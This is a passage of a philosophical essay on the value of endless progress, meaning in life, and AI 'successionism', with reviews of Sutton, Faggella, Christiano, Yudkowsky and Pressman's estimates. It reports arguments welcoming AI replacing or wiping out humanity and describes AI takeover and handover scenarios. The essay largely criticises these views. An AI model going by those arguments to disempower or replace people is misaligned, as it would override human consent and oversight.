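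Niiniluoto agrees that we can't derive standards for a good life from the facts of history. But he thinks that once people have chosen a standard, the facts can show whether they have made progress by it. He also objects to von Wright's measure, because a drug could keep everyone content, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and people can become more satisfied by lowering their ambitions. Von Wright himself had argued in an earlier book that welfare depends on objective conditions as well as on how people feel.

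Different standards of progress can rank the same country very differently. Norway came first in the United Nations' Human Development Index for 2010, which combines health, education and living standards. In the Happy Planet Index, which also takes environmental damage into account, Niiniluoto reports that Norway came 86th and Costa Rica came first. A country could rise in one index every year while falling in the other, and its citizens couldn't work out from the statistics alone which index to care about.

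Von Wright's argument counts against the claim that history has proved the value of progress. It doesn't show that progress is impossible or worthless, and he didn't think people should stop working for it. Niiniluoto similarly holds that no law of history guarantees progress but that people have a duty to try to bring it about.

Niiniluoto's reply is not enough to justify valuing progress for its own sake. Citizens who choose a standard can check whether they are doing better by it, but that check doesn't show whether the improvement has value beyond the better conditions it brings.

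### What a defender has to assume

To value a series of improvements, a defender of progress has to assume that its stages can be ranked on one scale. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in *The Idea of History*, asked what entitles us to call a bird an improvement on the archaeopteryx, its possible ancestor. He thought the bird was just different, and that each animal was trying to be itself. The art historian Alois Riegl said much the same about artistic styles, and if he was right, painting didn't improve or decline between Rembrandt and Picasso.

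Even when we can compare two cases of progress, we may not be able to give them exact numbers. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses an argument of this kind about Eve, who has overcome her prejudices, and Charlie, who has become very compassionate. Suppose neither has made more moral progress than the other. If their progress were exactly equal, any small improvement in Eve would put her ahead. But it may be reasonable to deny that becoming slightly less prejudiced would do so. Their progress would then be only roughly comparable, and we couldn't work out a precise bonus for it.

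A defender also has to assume that a rise can be good even when different people live through different parts of it. In the improving holiday, the family that puts up with the first day also enjoys the last one. If the five numbers stood for five generations, the people at level 1 would be dead before anyone reached level 5. Someone could still think the whole history was better for rising, but it wouldn't be better for the people at the beginning.

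The most important assumption is that getting better has value of its own. A defender can't prove this by pointing to cures or comforts, because those only show that progress is a good means. Nothing that people value for its own sake can be proved valuable by its benefits, so the lack of such a proof isn't a special weakness of progress. But the claim isn't obvious, since people can think carefully about the two holidays and still disagree about whether the order of the days matters.

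## Does endless progress give a life meaning?

Someone who sees no difference between the two holidays might still want to take part in progress to have something to live for. The meaning of a life can refer to the purpose a person has, the purpose a person serves, or whether the life is worth living. If a spy hides messages in library books, the man who delivers the books may serve the spy's purpose without having it himself. A forger may have the purpose of making a perfect banknote, but that may not make his life any better. A woman with no great aim may still have a life worth living because it is full of friends.

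Progress could easily give someone a purpose to have or to serve. According to *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024), people once commonly saw history as a tale of progress, but philosophers are now more inclined to see it as the product of blind forces. A woman who held the older view could think of her work as serving history, whatever she intended by it. It is harder to say whether this would make her life worthwhile.

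Some philosophers define a meaningful life as one that has achieved purposes worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* points out that a moral life could also fit this definition. A man who paid his debts and kept his promises for eighty years would have achieved something worth choosing, but he might still wonder what purpose his life had served.

### Stepping back

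Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that human life is absurd because two attitudes clash. People take their lives seriously as they worry about exams, choose curtains and argue about politics. But they can also step back and look at their lives from outside, and then find they can justify their concerns only by appealing to other concerns of the same kind.

Nagel observed that people often try to escape absurdity by joining a larger purpose, such as the progress of history or the advance of science. He thought this couldn't work, because people can step back and question the larger purpose too. If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, we would know what our lives were for, but we wouldn't find them any more meaningful.

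Making a purpose endless does not show why it matters. A scientist who always had more to discover would never reach a final achievement that she might doubt, and she could justify each discovery by the next one. But she could still ask why the whole series matters, and she could not answer by pointing to a later discovery, because it would belong to the series too. Nagel remarked that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd.

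This doesn't make progress unreasonable. Nagel also pointed out that someone with a headache needs no further reason to take an aspirin. Being able to doubt something doesn't show that the doubt is justified. A father can step back and ask whether his children's happiness matters, and the answer may be that it does.

Robert Nozick saw meaning as a strong connection to something beyond one's own limits, as Chang and Pitassi (2020) explain in *The Relational Account of Meaning in Life*. If a nurse's work gets its meaning from the hospital, we can ask where the hospital gets its meaning, and so on. Nozick thought these questions could stop at something with value of its own, such as the patients' lives. He wrote that "There are many numbers between zero and infinity," so this value needn't be infinite.

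If Nozick is right, an endless chain of discoveries gives a life no meaning when each discovery matters only because it leads to the next. But if the first discovery is valuable, the chain gives some meaning straight away. Endless progress could still add to that meaning, because Nozick thought a life has more meaning when it connects to a greater variety of values.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objected that some meaningful achievements, such as overcoming an addiction, don't seem to involve anything outside the person. Chang and Pitassi answer some of his examples by suggesting that a physicist who discovers a particle connects with facts about the world. By the same reasoning, the prover would be connected to something beyond itself even if nobody read its theorems. They find another of Metz's objections more persuasive. If meaning is just connection to value, it is unclear what the word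 "meaning" adds, since the philosopher Stephen Darwall has given almost the same account of human welfare. Asking whether endless progress makes a life meaningful may then be little more than asking whether it is good for the person who lives that life.

### A stone that gets heavier

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) thinks meaning is different from happiness and morality. She argues it comes from loving something worthy of love and actively engaging with it, so that "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Someone who does valuable work but feels alienated from it lacks the attraction. A man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand has the attraction, but Wolf doubts the copying is worthy of it.

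Wolf's main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, only for it to roll back down each time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and gave him a drug that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make his life a good one. Wolf thinks something would still be missing, because nothing ever comes of his work. It wouldn't help much if the rolling stone scared vultures away from a nearby village without his knowing or caring, because protecting the village wouldn't be his purpose.

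Now suppose the stone gets a little heavier every day, and Sisyphus becomes a little stronger and more skilful, forever. He is now making endless progress at something he loves. A perfectionist like Hurka might see some good in his growing skill, but the work is as pointless as before, so by Wolf's standard the improvement wouldn't make his life meaningful. If he were carrying stones to build a hospital and cared about the patients, his life could be meaningful even if he never got better at the work.

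People often say that a good life requires involvement in something larger than oneself. Wolf points out that physical size can't be what matters, since Sisyphus's stone may be very large. She also denies that the thing has to be more valuable than the person, since someone can find meaning in caring for one frail parent. The growth of knowledge across the galaxy would be a larger project than caring for a parent, but its size wouldn't make it a better source of meaning.

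Wolf's account depends on some things being worthier than others, but she doesn't offer a test for worth. In *Meaning in Life*, Wolf (2014) says that we can't determine what counts as a worthy object from a totally neutral and impersonal point of view. That is reasonable, but it leaves a defender of progress with no quick way to show that progress is worthy. A follower of Taylor could also deny that a fulfilled Sisyphus is missing anything, and Wolf's argument against this rests largely on how Sisyphus's life strikes us.

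### After the project succeeds

Even worthwhile projects can leave people feeling empty when they succeed. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Kieran Setiya (2014) describes finishing one essay after another and asking whether that is all there is, even though he still has good reasons to write each one. He thinks living forever wouldn't cure the feeling, because it would only give him more essays to write.

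Setiya's example is John Stuart Mill, who had his crisis at twenty, when he realised that he wouldn't be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. Mill later concluded that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, but Setiya points out that this can't explain the crisis, since Mill was already devoted to improving the world. A better explanation is that Mill's life contained nothing worth doing except reducing other people's suffering. If everyone stopped suffering, he would have nothing left to do, but it would be insane to create more injustice to keep reformers busy. Mill recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poems, which gave him a pleasure that didn't depend on having problems to fix.

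MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* explains that Setiya also distinguishes goal-driven projects, which he calls "telic", from the Greek word for goal, from "atelic" activities, which have no built-in end point. Completing a telic project, such as writing a book, removes it from one's life, even if it was a great success. Doing an atelic activity, such as spending time with friends, doesn't use it up. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, a blog post about Setiya's paper, quotes his advice to "solve the problem or seek the truth in order to be at work".

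Nobody could complete endless progress, but it consists largely of projects that people do complete. A scientist who cares only about results will therefore keep losing the projects she values by finishing them. If she loves investigating, she has what she wants even on an afternoon when she discovers nothing. Setiya's advice therefore supports a love of inquiry more than a love of progress. A mathematician who followed it could be happy thinking through old proofs without producing new ones.

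Finished projects can also go on mattering if later ones build on them. Antti Kauppinen's *Meaningfulness and Time* compares several imaginary lives that contain the same total well-being. James, a night janitor, sees two drug dealers shoot each other, takes their $10 million, and spends a decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. Maria starts out equally badly off, studies at night, and becomes a leading scientist. Both lives improve by the same amount, so Brentano's preference for improvement gives no reason to rank one above the other, but Kauppinen thinks Maria's is better. He even prefers the declining life of Joan, who founds a clinic in Africa, sees soldiers destroy it, and ends up in a dull night job, to James's.

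These comparisons require us to ignore the good that Maria and Joan did for other people, and it is hard to be sure that we have.

Kauppinen thinks a life is most meaningful when it has several valuable goals and its earlier efforts help with later ones. He contrasts this with the lives of two lecturers. One repeats the same temporary job every year, and the other leaves to become a nurse and then a reporter without using anything she has learned. Both may do valuable work throughout. A life devoted to one aim, such as curing breast cancer, is more coherent than theirs, but it depends entirely on success, and even friendship and marriage would have to serve the aim.

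*What makes a life meaningful*, a study of ordinary people's judgments, found that the order and coherence of a life's parts affect how meaningful people think it is. This is evidence that Kauppinen has captured a common idea of meaning, though that idea could be mistaken.

Kauppinen's account gives progress a larger role than Wolf's does, but it doesn't require life to keep getting better. An old soldier who visits schools to talk about the evils of war may be doing something less impressive than the rescue he carried out in his youth, but the visits still make his life more meaningful because they build on that past. He can do this in an ordinary lifetime, with declining abilities. Someone whose only aim was endless progress would never run out of things to do, but she would have to treat her friendships as a means to that progress.

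### Three hundred years at forty-two

Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a woman in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir and remains forty-two for three hundred years. She becomes bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses another dose.

Williams thought people need "categorical desires", which give them a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel can be one, but wanting a dentist to fix a sore tooth isn't, because that matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. He argued that if someone who lives forever keeps the same character, eventually everything that could happen to them and mean something to them will have happened. If their character keeps changing, they may have no reason now to want the life of the very different person they will become.

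Williams considered whether endless intellectual inquiry could solve the problem. He replied that someone who lost himself completely in inquiry might no longer have the kind of continuing life he had wanted for himself.

Other philosophers, such as John Martin Fischer, answer that many pleasures don't wear out if people leave enough time between them. Someone who loved a piece of music last year can love it again this year. Setiya also doubts that eternal life would be bad for a person.

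Yudkowsky offered a more ambitious reply in a series of blog posts from 2008 and 2009 on what he called fun theory. He asked how much fun there is to have, and whether people would ever run out. One post discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky didn't want a future like that. He thought real novelty has to teach a person something, and the next table leg teaches the carver almost nothing.

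A mind of fixed size can learn only so much, so Yudkowsky thought people who lived long enough would have to become more intelligent. They would get bored faster, but they could also take on challenges that they couldn't have understood before. A rough calculation suggests that the growth could be slow. A mind that stores $n$ bits can be in at most $2^n$ different states. If it entered a new state every second, then with only 60 bits it could go on for

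$$2^{60}\text{ seconds}\approx 37\text{ billion years}$$

without repeating itself, and each extra bit would double the time. Of course, most of these states would be about as interesting as pages of random letters. The number of possible states can't tell us how many important ideas there are. A baby who learns that objects still exist when she can't see them has made a bigger discovery than most adults make in a year.

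Growing minds also face the other half of Williams's dilemma, which is his requirement that a future life appeal to the person who is going to live it. Yudkowsky suggested that people should grow slowly enough to make their new intelligence part of themselves, and this seems a fair reply. A six-year-old may see nothing appealing in an adult's interest in gardening or politics, but it is still good for her to grow up. It is less clear whether a change over a million years would be good for her if it left none of her original interests.

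If Yudkowsky is right, people have a reason to want endless growth, but it resembles Leibniz's. They need new things to keep enjoying life.

### When there is nothing left to solve

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem and machines did every useful job better than they could. Such technology could also stop people from feeling bored, so he asks separately whether their lives would still be interesting. The man carving table legs never feels bored, but his life would soon bore anyone watching him.

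Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), recounts one of Bostrom's more unsettling suggestions, that loving parents might let robots bring up their children. A robot would never lose patience, so a parent who sometimes does might be selfish to insist on raising the child instead. Lederman is unsure. He thinks the value of people caring for each other might outweigh the benefit of machines doing it better.

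People could still find purpose in other ways. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her wouldn't help. Lederman thinks learning a piano piece or training for a marathon could give people purpose in a similar way.

The philosopher Lederman grew up thinking discovery was one of the best things a person could do. He compares today's leading mathematicians to polar explorers such as Robert Falcon Scott, who was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had reached the South Pole a month before him. If AI systems discovered everything worth discovering, humans could no longer live as discoverers, because they could no longer be first.

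He now thinks being first isn't what matters. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he still saved a great many people.

But Fleming couldn't have asked the alien, so the world still needed his discovery, whereas people living alongside a brilliant AI could ask it for the answer. The example shows that someone can lose priority without losing anything important, but not that someone can stop being needed without such a loss. Lederman discusses being needed separately. He accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that no longer doing so would be a real loss, but he thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprived someone of the chance to be a hero.

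He expects to grieve anyway. He compares the loss to the slow disappearance of the dialects in an Italian valley, where people once had separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people can miss that world without wanting to go back to its poverty. He also thinks some truths, perhaps including mathematical ones, are good to understand even if a machine has understood them first.

This doesn't remove Lederman's other fear. He understands enough of today's science and art to feel part of a shared effort, but the work of superintelligent machines might be as incomprehensible to him as ours is to a cockroach. This would matter on Wolf's account because she thinks meaning requires active engagement, and people can't engage with something they don't understand at all. AI systems could therefore make endless and very valuable progress that gives people less meaning than singing in a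 village choir does.

People also differ in how much they want meaning. One reader of Lederman's essay replied that he had been retired for over four years and spent his time on films, books and video games. He wrote that he was happy and wasn't looking for meaning.

### Does an AI need meaning?

An AI might be even less troubled than this reader. Nagel thought a mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't step back and see that it is only a mouse. An advanced AI could presumably step back and see that its goal was an accident of training. But this would disturb it only if it also wanted its goals to be justified, as many people do.

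The other human troubles also depend on feelings that an AI may not have. An AI can explore without feeling bored, so it could keep the same character for a million years without suffering as the woman in Čapek's play does. It could finish one project and start the next without wondering whether that was all there was.

Wolf could imagine only two ways for Sisyphus to love rolling stones. Either the drug had deluded him about what he was doing, or it had dulled his mind so he no longer noticed the futility. An AI could be a third case. If its makers had given it this goal from the start, it could love rolling stones while clearly understanding physics, history and its own situation, and without having lost any ability. Wolf could still consider its existence meaningless, since nothing would come of the stones, but that judgment wouldn't give the AI a motive to stop.

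So we can't argue that a superintelligence will pursue endless discovery because any lesser aim would leave it unfulfilled. That argument assumes it has a human need that some humans don't feel strongly. Training on human writing could give an AI this need, or only the habit of talking about it.

Even an AI that wanted its existence to be meaningful might not choose endless progress. If Wolf is right, it could find meaning in looking after one sick person.

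## Would progress without humans be worth anything?

An AI civilisation might go on proving theorems and exploring planets long after humans had lost control of it or died out. Some people think this would be a triumph even if no humans were left. Others think it would be worthless, and still others think its worth would depend on what the AIs were like.

People who would welcome progress without humans are often called successionists. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who also want something posthuman to replace our species, but hope to be part of it by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. If that worked, they would still be around to enjoy the progress. It is harder to justify the value of progress in a future that contains nobody who was ever human.

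### Humanity's children

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers these machines "ourselves in more potent form". This view is easier to accept than it may sound, because everyone who dies already leaves the world to people with different ideas, and a descendant ten generations from now will carry, on average, about a thousandth of your DNA. A machine that had learned from human books and was continuing human mathematics might have more in common with you than that descendant would.

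Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who received the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AIs to children. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay about the "cheerful apocalyptics", Price's name for a group that Landymore describes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

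That may be true, but the destruction of DNA isn't why people think murder is wrong. Parents restrain a child who is about to push another child off a roof, and courts lock up grown children who kill. Parents can also usually expect a baby to grow up wanting food, friends and affection, whereas an AI that had read every human book might still want only paperclips.

### From what will happen to what is good

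Succession could be inevitable and still be a disaster. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to expect it: no government can make everyone stop, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with most of the power. Sutton seemed to recognise that these reasons don't make the result good, since he said that people can choose whether to see the new minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

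*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He saw no way to avoid this, but said it wasn't the outcome he preferred. Someone else could consistently think that succession would be wonderful but will never happen. Land's prediction that minds devoted to intelligence will prevail likewise doesn't settle whether that would be good.

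Moravec argued that people should be indifferent to machines replacing them, because he expected selection to push human and machine minds alike towards whatever works best, so that minds like ours won't last long in any case. Pressman doubts this forecast, since a very capable planner with human values could steer the future somewhere else. But even a correct forecast wouldn't justify indifference, just as knowing they will die within eighty years doesn't stop people from minding if they die tomorrow.

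Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, appeals to physics, in a passage that Kulveit quotes. In simplified form, the reasoning goes:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy from its surroundings and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. So the universe favours futures in which matter has become better at this.
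3. Life and intelligence are examples of this process.
4. So people should help the process along.

The first three steps describe what happens, but the fourth recommends something, so the argument also needs the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards. That premise is hard to believe. A burning oil field turns energy into entropy very quickly, and entropy is highest in a uniform gas in which nothing interesting happens. An appeal to evolution has the same gap, because smallpox spread extremely well and people were right to eradicate it.

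The accelerationists have a better argument when they talk about spreading consciousness to the stars. A species that stays on one planet will eventually die with it, and if machines can survive where humans can't, building them may be the only way for conscious life to last. This is a serious reason to want machine descendants, but it depends on the value of conscious life, not of entropy, so it gives us no reason to welcome machines that spread everywhere and feel nothing.

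### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has thought more than most successionists about which machines should inherit the future. His interview series on the question includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*. He defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In 2025 he named consciousness and autopoiesis as two traits it should have. By autopoiesis he means the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience.

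He wants minds as far above people as people are above rodents. The comparison with other animals gives his view much of its appeal. Few people think it would have been better if evolution had stopped at the sea snail. A snail can't imagine music, jokes or friendship, and there may likewise be equally good things that humans can't imagine. A future that kept humans in charge forever might never contain them.

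But we make this judgment about snails using human values, and we happen to like what came after them. Evolution also produced things we don't value, such as tapeworms. The past shows that more complex minds can have new kinds of good in their lives, but not that every more capable mind will. The comparison is also discouraging for anyone who would be in the rodents' position, since humans mostly treat rats as pests and poison them.

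Faggella's two traits aren't enough by themselves, because a conscious being that kept inventing new forms of torture would have both. Like Dewey's burglar, it could grow in many directions and still be bad for everyone else. Faggella could answer that such a being would fail the part of his definition that requires moral value, but then whether a being qualifies would depend mostly on that requirement rather than on the two traits. He doesn't welcome every kind of succession, and his conversation with Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, included scenarios to avoid.

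Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar and no longer does, though he still finds the arguments compelling. But the value of a successor doesn't imply a duty to step aside, just as having a brilliant daughter doesn't oblige her parents to move out when she grows up.

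One of Faggella's guests, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, instead proposes in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* that a wiser civilisation should succeed us, and that AI could help to bring it about. Humans could be part of that civilisation.

in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. People with links to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Brad Carson, a former congressman, protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told the dissenters that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with them.

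### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with extraordinary technology and economic growth but no conscious beings, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. It could come about gradually if digital minds competed for work and each saved money by handing some of its thinking to specialised programs. If conscious thought cost more than unconscious processing that did the same job, firms that kept any conscious minds would eventually go out of business. The society would still publish physics research and design better computers, and an observer might notice no change.

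In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one full of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist. Someone who thinks progress can have value without conscious beings could say the same about a universe full of elegant proofs.

But it is hard to imagine the beautiful world without imagining looking at it, which brings back a spectator. Moore later changed his mind, and in *Ethics* (1912) he was inclined to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some consciousness. I think most people who try the experiment carefully will agree with his later view. Adding books to a library that nobody will ever use doesn't seem to improve anything, even if the books are wonderful.

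Many people who are friendly to succession accept this condition. In Faggella's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees makes stepping aside depend on whether the AIs are conscious. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. A language model can describe an inner life fluently just from having read millions of humans describe theirs. Even if the first AI successors were conscious, their descendants might not be, since an AI that didn't value its own consciousness could remove it to save computing power.

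### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

Consciousness isn't enough either, because a conscious civilisation could be miserable or cruel. In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what people want, would still be morally valuable. He asked when such an AI would be a good successor, one to which people could reasonably hand over the universe.

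Christiano separated this question from whether an AI deserves sympathy. An AI could deserve sympathy, as a frightened dog does, without being fit to hold power. He worried that people would confuse the two, because a machine that pleads convincingly for its freedom could gain power it isn't fit to use. He also considered a standard based on reciprocity, which favours minds that would have been just as generous in our position. This standard at least depends on character, which neither intelligence nor consciousness guarantees.

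Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), he argued that a future not shaped by human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. AIs with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever, like the cheesecake-eater. If they had every human value except valuing consciousness, they would build Bostrom's society. Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose absence alone would be fatal, though he didn't claim this of every value.

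We can compare his view with a more forgiving one. Let $x_1,\ldots,x_6$ measure how fully a future has each of six components of value, from 0 to 1. The future's value could be their average or their product:

$$V_{\text{avg}}=\frac{x_1+\cdots+x_6}{6},\qquad V_{\text{prod}}=x_1x_2\cdots x_6$$

If five of the six components score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is still 0.83, but the product is 0. The product seems right for consciousness, since kindness and fun are worth little if nobody feels them. For a sense of humour, it seems to lower the score too much. A society without jokes would be worse than ours, but parents there could still love their children.

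A missing value matters more in a very powerful agent. A farmer who doesn't care about beauty still lives among trees and sunsets, because he can't replace them. An AI that rebuilt the galaxy without caring about beauty would leave only the beautiful things that happened to be useful to it. So Yudkowsky's thesis is more plausible for a superintelligence than for an agent with ordinary human power.

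### Pressman's estimate

Pressman thinks AI successors would probably keep much of what matters. He says he roughly agrees with Yudkowsky, who told Faggella in an interview that a good future has "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman divided this into six conditions and gave each a probability.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The successors are conscious | 0.80 |
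| There is more than one of them | 0.90 |
| They care about each other | 0.99 |
| They get bored | 0.90 |
| They don't just manipulate their own reward | 0.80 |
| They keep actively learning | 0.90 |

Multiplying these gives 0.46. Pressman lowered the figure to one third because he hadn't listed everything that matters. He gave a 50% chance to a seventh condition, that the successors feel they have a will of their own, but left it out because he doesn't think a future needs it to be valuable. Including it would have halved the product to 0.23, so the estimate depends as much on which conditions he chose as on the probabilities he gave them.

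Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent, as a commenter pointed out. They probably aren't. Pressman himself expects beings that want to have fun to care about each other, because they will want to have it together. Without independence, the probability that all six hold could be anywhere between

$$1-(0.2+0.1+0.01+0.1+0.2+0.1)=0.29$$

and 0.80, the lowest single probability. The lower figure assumes that the failures never overlap, and the higher one that they overlap as much as possible.

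Pressman also multiplied the chances of failure to estimate how likely it was that nothing of value would survive, and got about 4 in 10 million. The assumption of independence matters far more here, because a single cause, such as a design that leaves out everything humanlike, could make all six conditions fail together. The probability could then be as high as 1%, 25,000 times his figure. He says that he had previously put this outcome below 1%, and that the new number seems a little extreme.

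Another commenter objected that this calculation assumes each condition contributes some of the value. If each contributed a sixth, the expected value would be 88% of the maximum. But if a future that fails even one condition is nearly worthless, Pressman's own numbers imply a 54% chance of that outcome. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so most of the disagreement is about what makes a future good.

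Someone else pointed out that successors could meet every condition on the list (being conscious and sociable, avoiding loops, learning constantly and insisting on real paperclips) and still make paperclips. This is a good objection to treating the list as complete. But such a civilisation might still be worth something, since humans make a great deal of plastic and also have happy lives. Its worth would depend on how much of the galaxy the paperclips left for anyone to live in.

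Pressman uses his view of successors to compare two risks. He supposes that a thirty-year pause in AI development carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that ends industrial civilisation for good. Continuing carries a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone and fill the universe with a civilisation 70% as valuable as ours would have been. If a human future is worth 1 and the aftermath of the war counts as roughly 0, pausing is worth 0.85 and continuing is worth

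$$0.9+0.1\times0.7=0.97$$

Pressman would continue, but says he would choose the pause if the AIs were going to be paperclip-makers. These numbers don't support that choice, because continuing is worth 0.90 even with worthless successors. To prefer the pause, he would have to value a universe of paperclips at less than −0.5, much worse than an empty one. Most of the case for continuing comes from his guess that a pause is more dangerous, so people who disagree with him about nuclear war can dispute his conclusion without arguing about successors.

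### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people come to believe that AI should succeed humanity, setting aside whether they are right. He thinks people who build AI face an uncomfortable conflict, because most of them know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good. Many are also sad that machines may make their skills pointless, and afraid of being on the losing side of history. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of this, because it lets them see themselves as heroes and what humans lose as progress.

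He expects such stories to spread by something like natural selection. People recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that relieve the most tension. The old ideas include disgust at human cruelty, respect for civil rights movements, love of one's children and faith in progress. AI systems may spread the stories too, since a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious may get them to protect it.

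This story is plausible, but Kulveit offers little evidence that it explains much. It predicts that the pressure should be stronger among people closer to advanced AI. A survey could test this by comparing researchers at the leading labs with equally well-informed people elsewhere. Even if more of the lab researchers believed in succession, that might be because they had seen more of what AI can do.

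An explanation of why people believe something can't show that it is false. Someone could similarly explain the belief that humans are irreplaceable by pointing out that it comforts humans. Kulveit acknowledges that he is explaining the spread of these views, though he considers them false and dangerous. A more useful point is his direct objection that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get is good. The sea snail argument supports only the modest claim.

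### Without people's consent

Even a splendid future wouldn't give anyone the right to bring it about by force. Kulveit points out that most people want their children to inherit the world, so succession would mainly have to happen through force or trickery. If a stranger could turn your house into an excellent hospital, he would have a reason to offer to buy it, but he wouldn't have the right to kill you and take it.

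Successionists could reply that governments sometimes force people to sell their homes to make way for a hospital. But the owners survive, get compensation and can go to court. Pressman, who thinks the successors' future could be very valuable, still calls deliberately engineering humanity's replacement an atrocity. So someone can value the result highly without thinking it is permissible to cause it, just as they can admire poems by conquerors' descendants without thinking the poems justify the conquest.

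The objection would be weaker if everyone alive decided, without pressure, to have no more children and to let AIs carry on. Nobody would lose their life or home. Kulveit would still object, because he thinks the living have no right to decide this for all future humans, and that it would betray ancestors who struggled to keep humanity going. These reasons are weaker than the one against killing. People who never exist can't suffer from the choice, and ancestors don't usually have a veto over whether their descendants have children. But real agreement on this scale is very unlikely, and a majority vote wouldn't entitle anyone to kill the minority.

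A less extreme possibility is that humans survive but hand control to AI. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he doesn't consider worse is not building superintelligent AI. But a few thousand engineers being resigned to a handover doesn't mean that the rest of humanity consents to it.

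Chakrabarti (2025) makes a related request in an open letter to future AIs, asking any AI that thinks its values match humanity's to hold long discussions with a reasonably representative group of people before replacing anyone. Chakrabarti also tries to give reasons that don't depend on caring about humans. An AI will probably know more later than it does now, so it should avoid destroying something it might come to value. And if it isn't conscious but comes to think that consciousness matters, surviving humans might create conscious superintelligences.

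The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so AIs that left humans the Sun and its planets would give up about one part in 100 billion of the stars available to them. Someone who values only the total amount of intelligence would therefore gain almost nothing by removing people. The AIs would give up a larger share of their resources while they had only Earth, but that share would shrink once they could build elsewhere.
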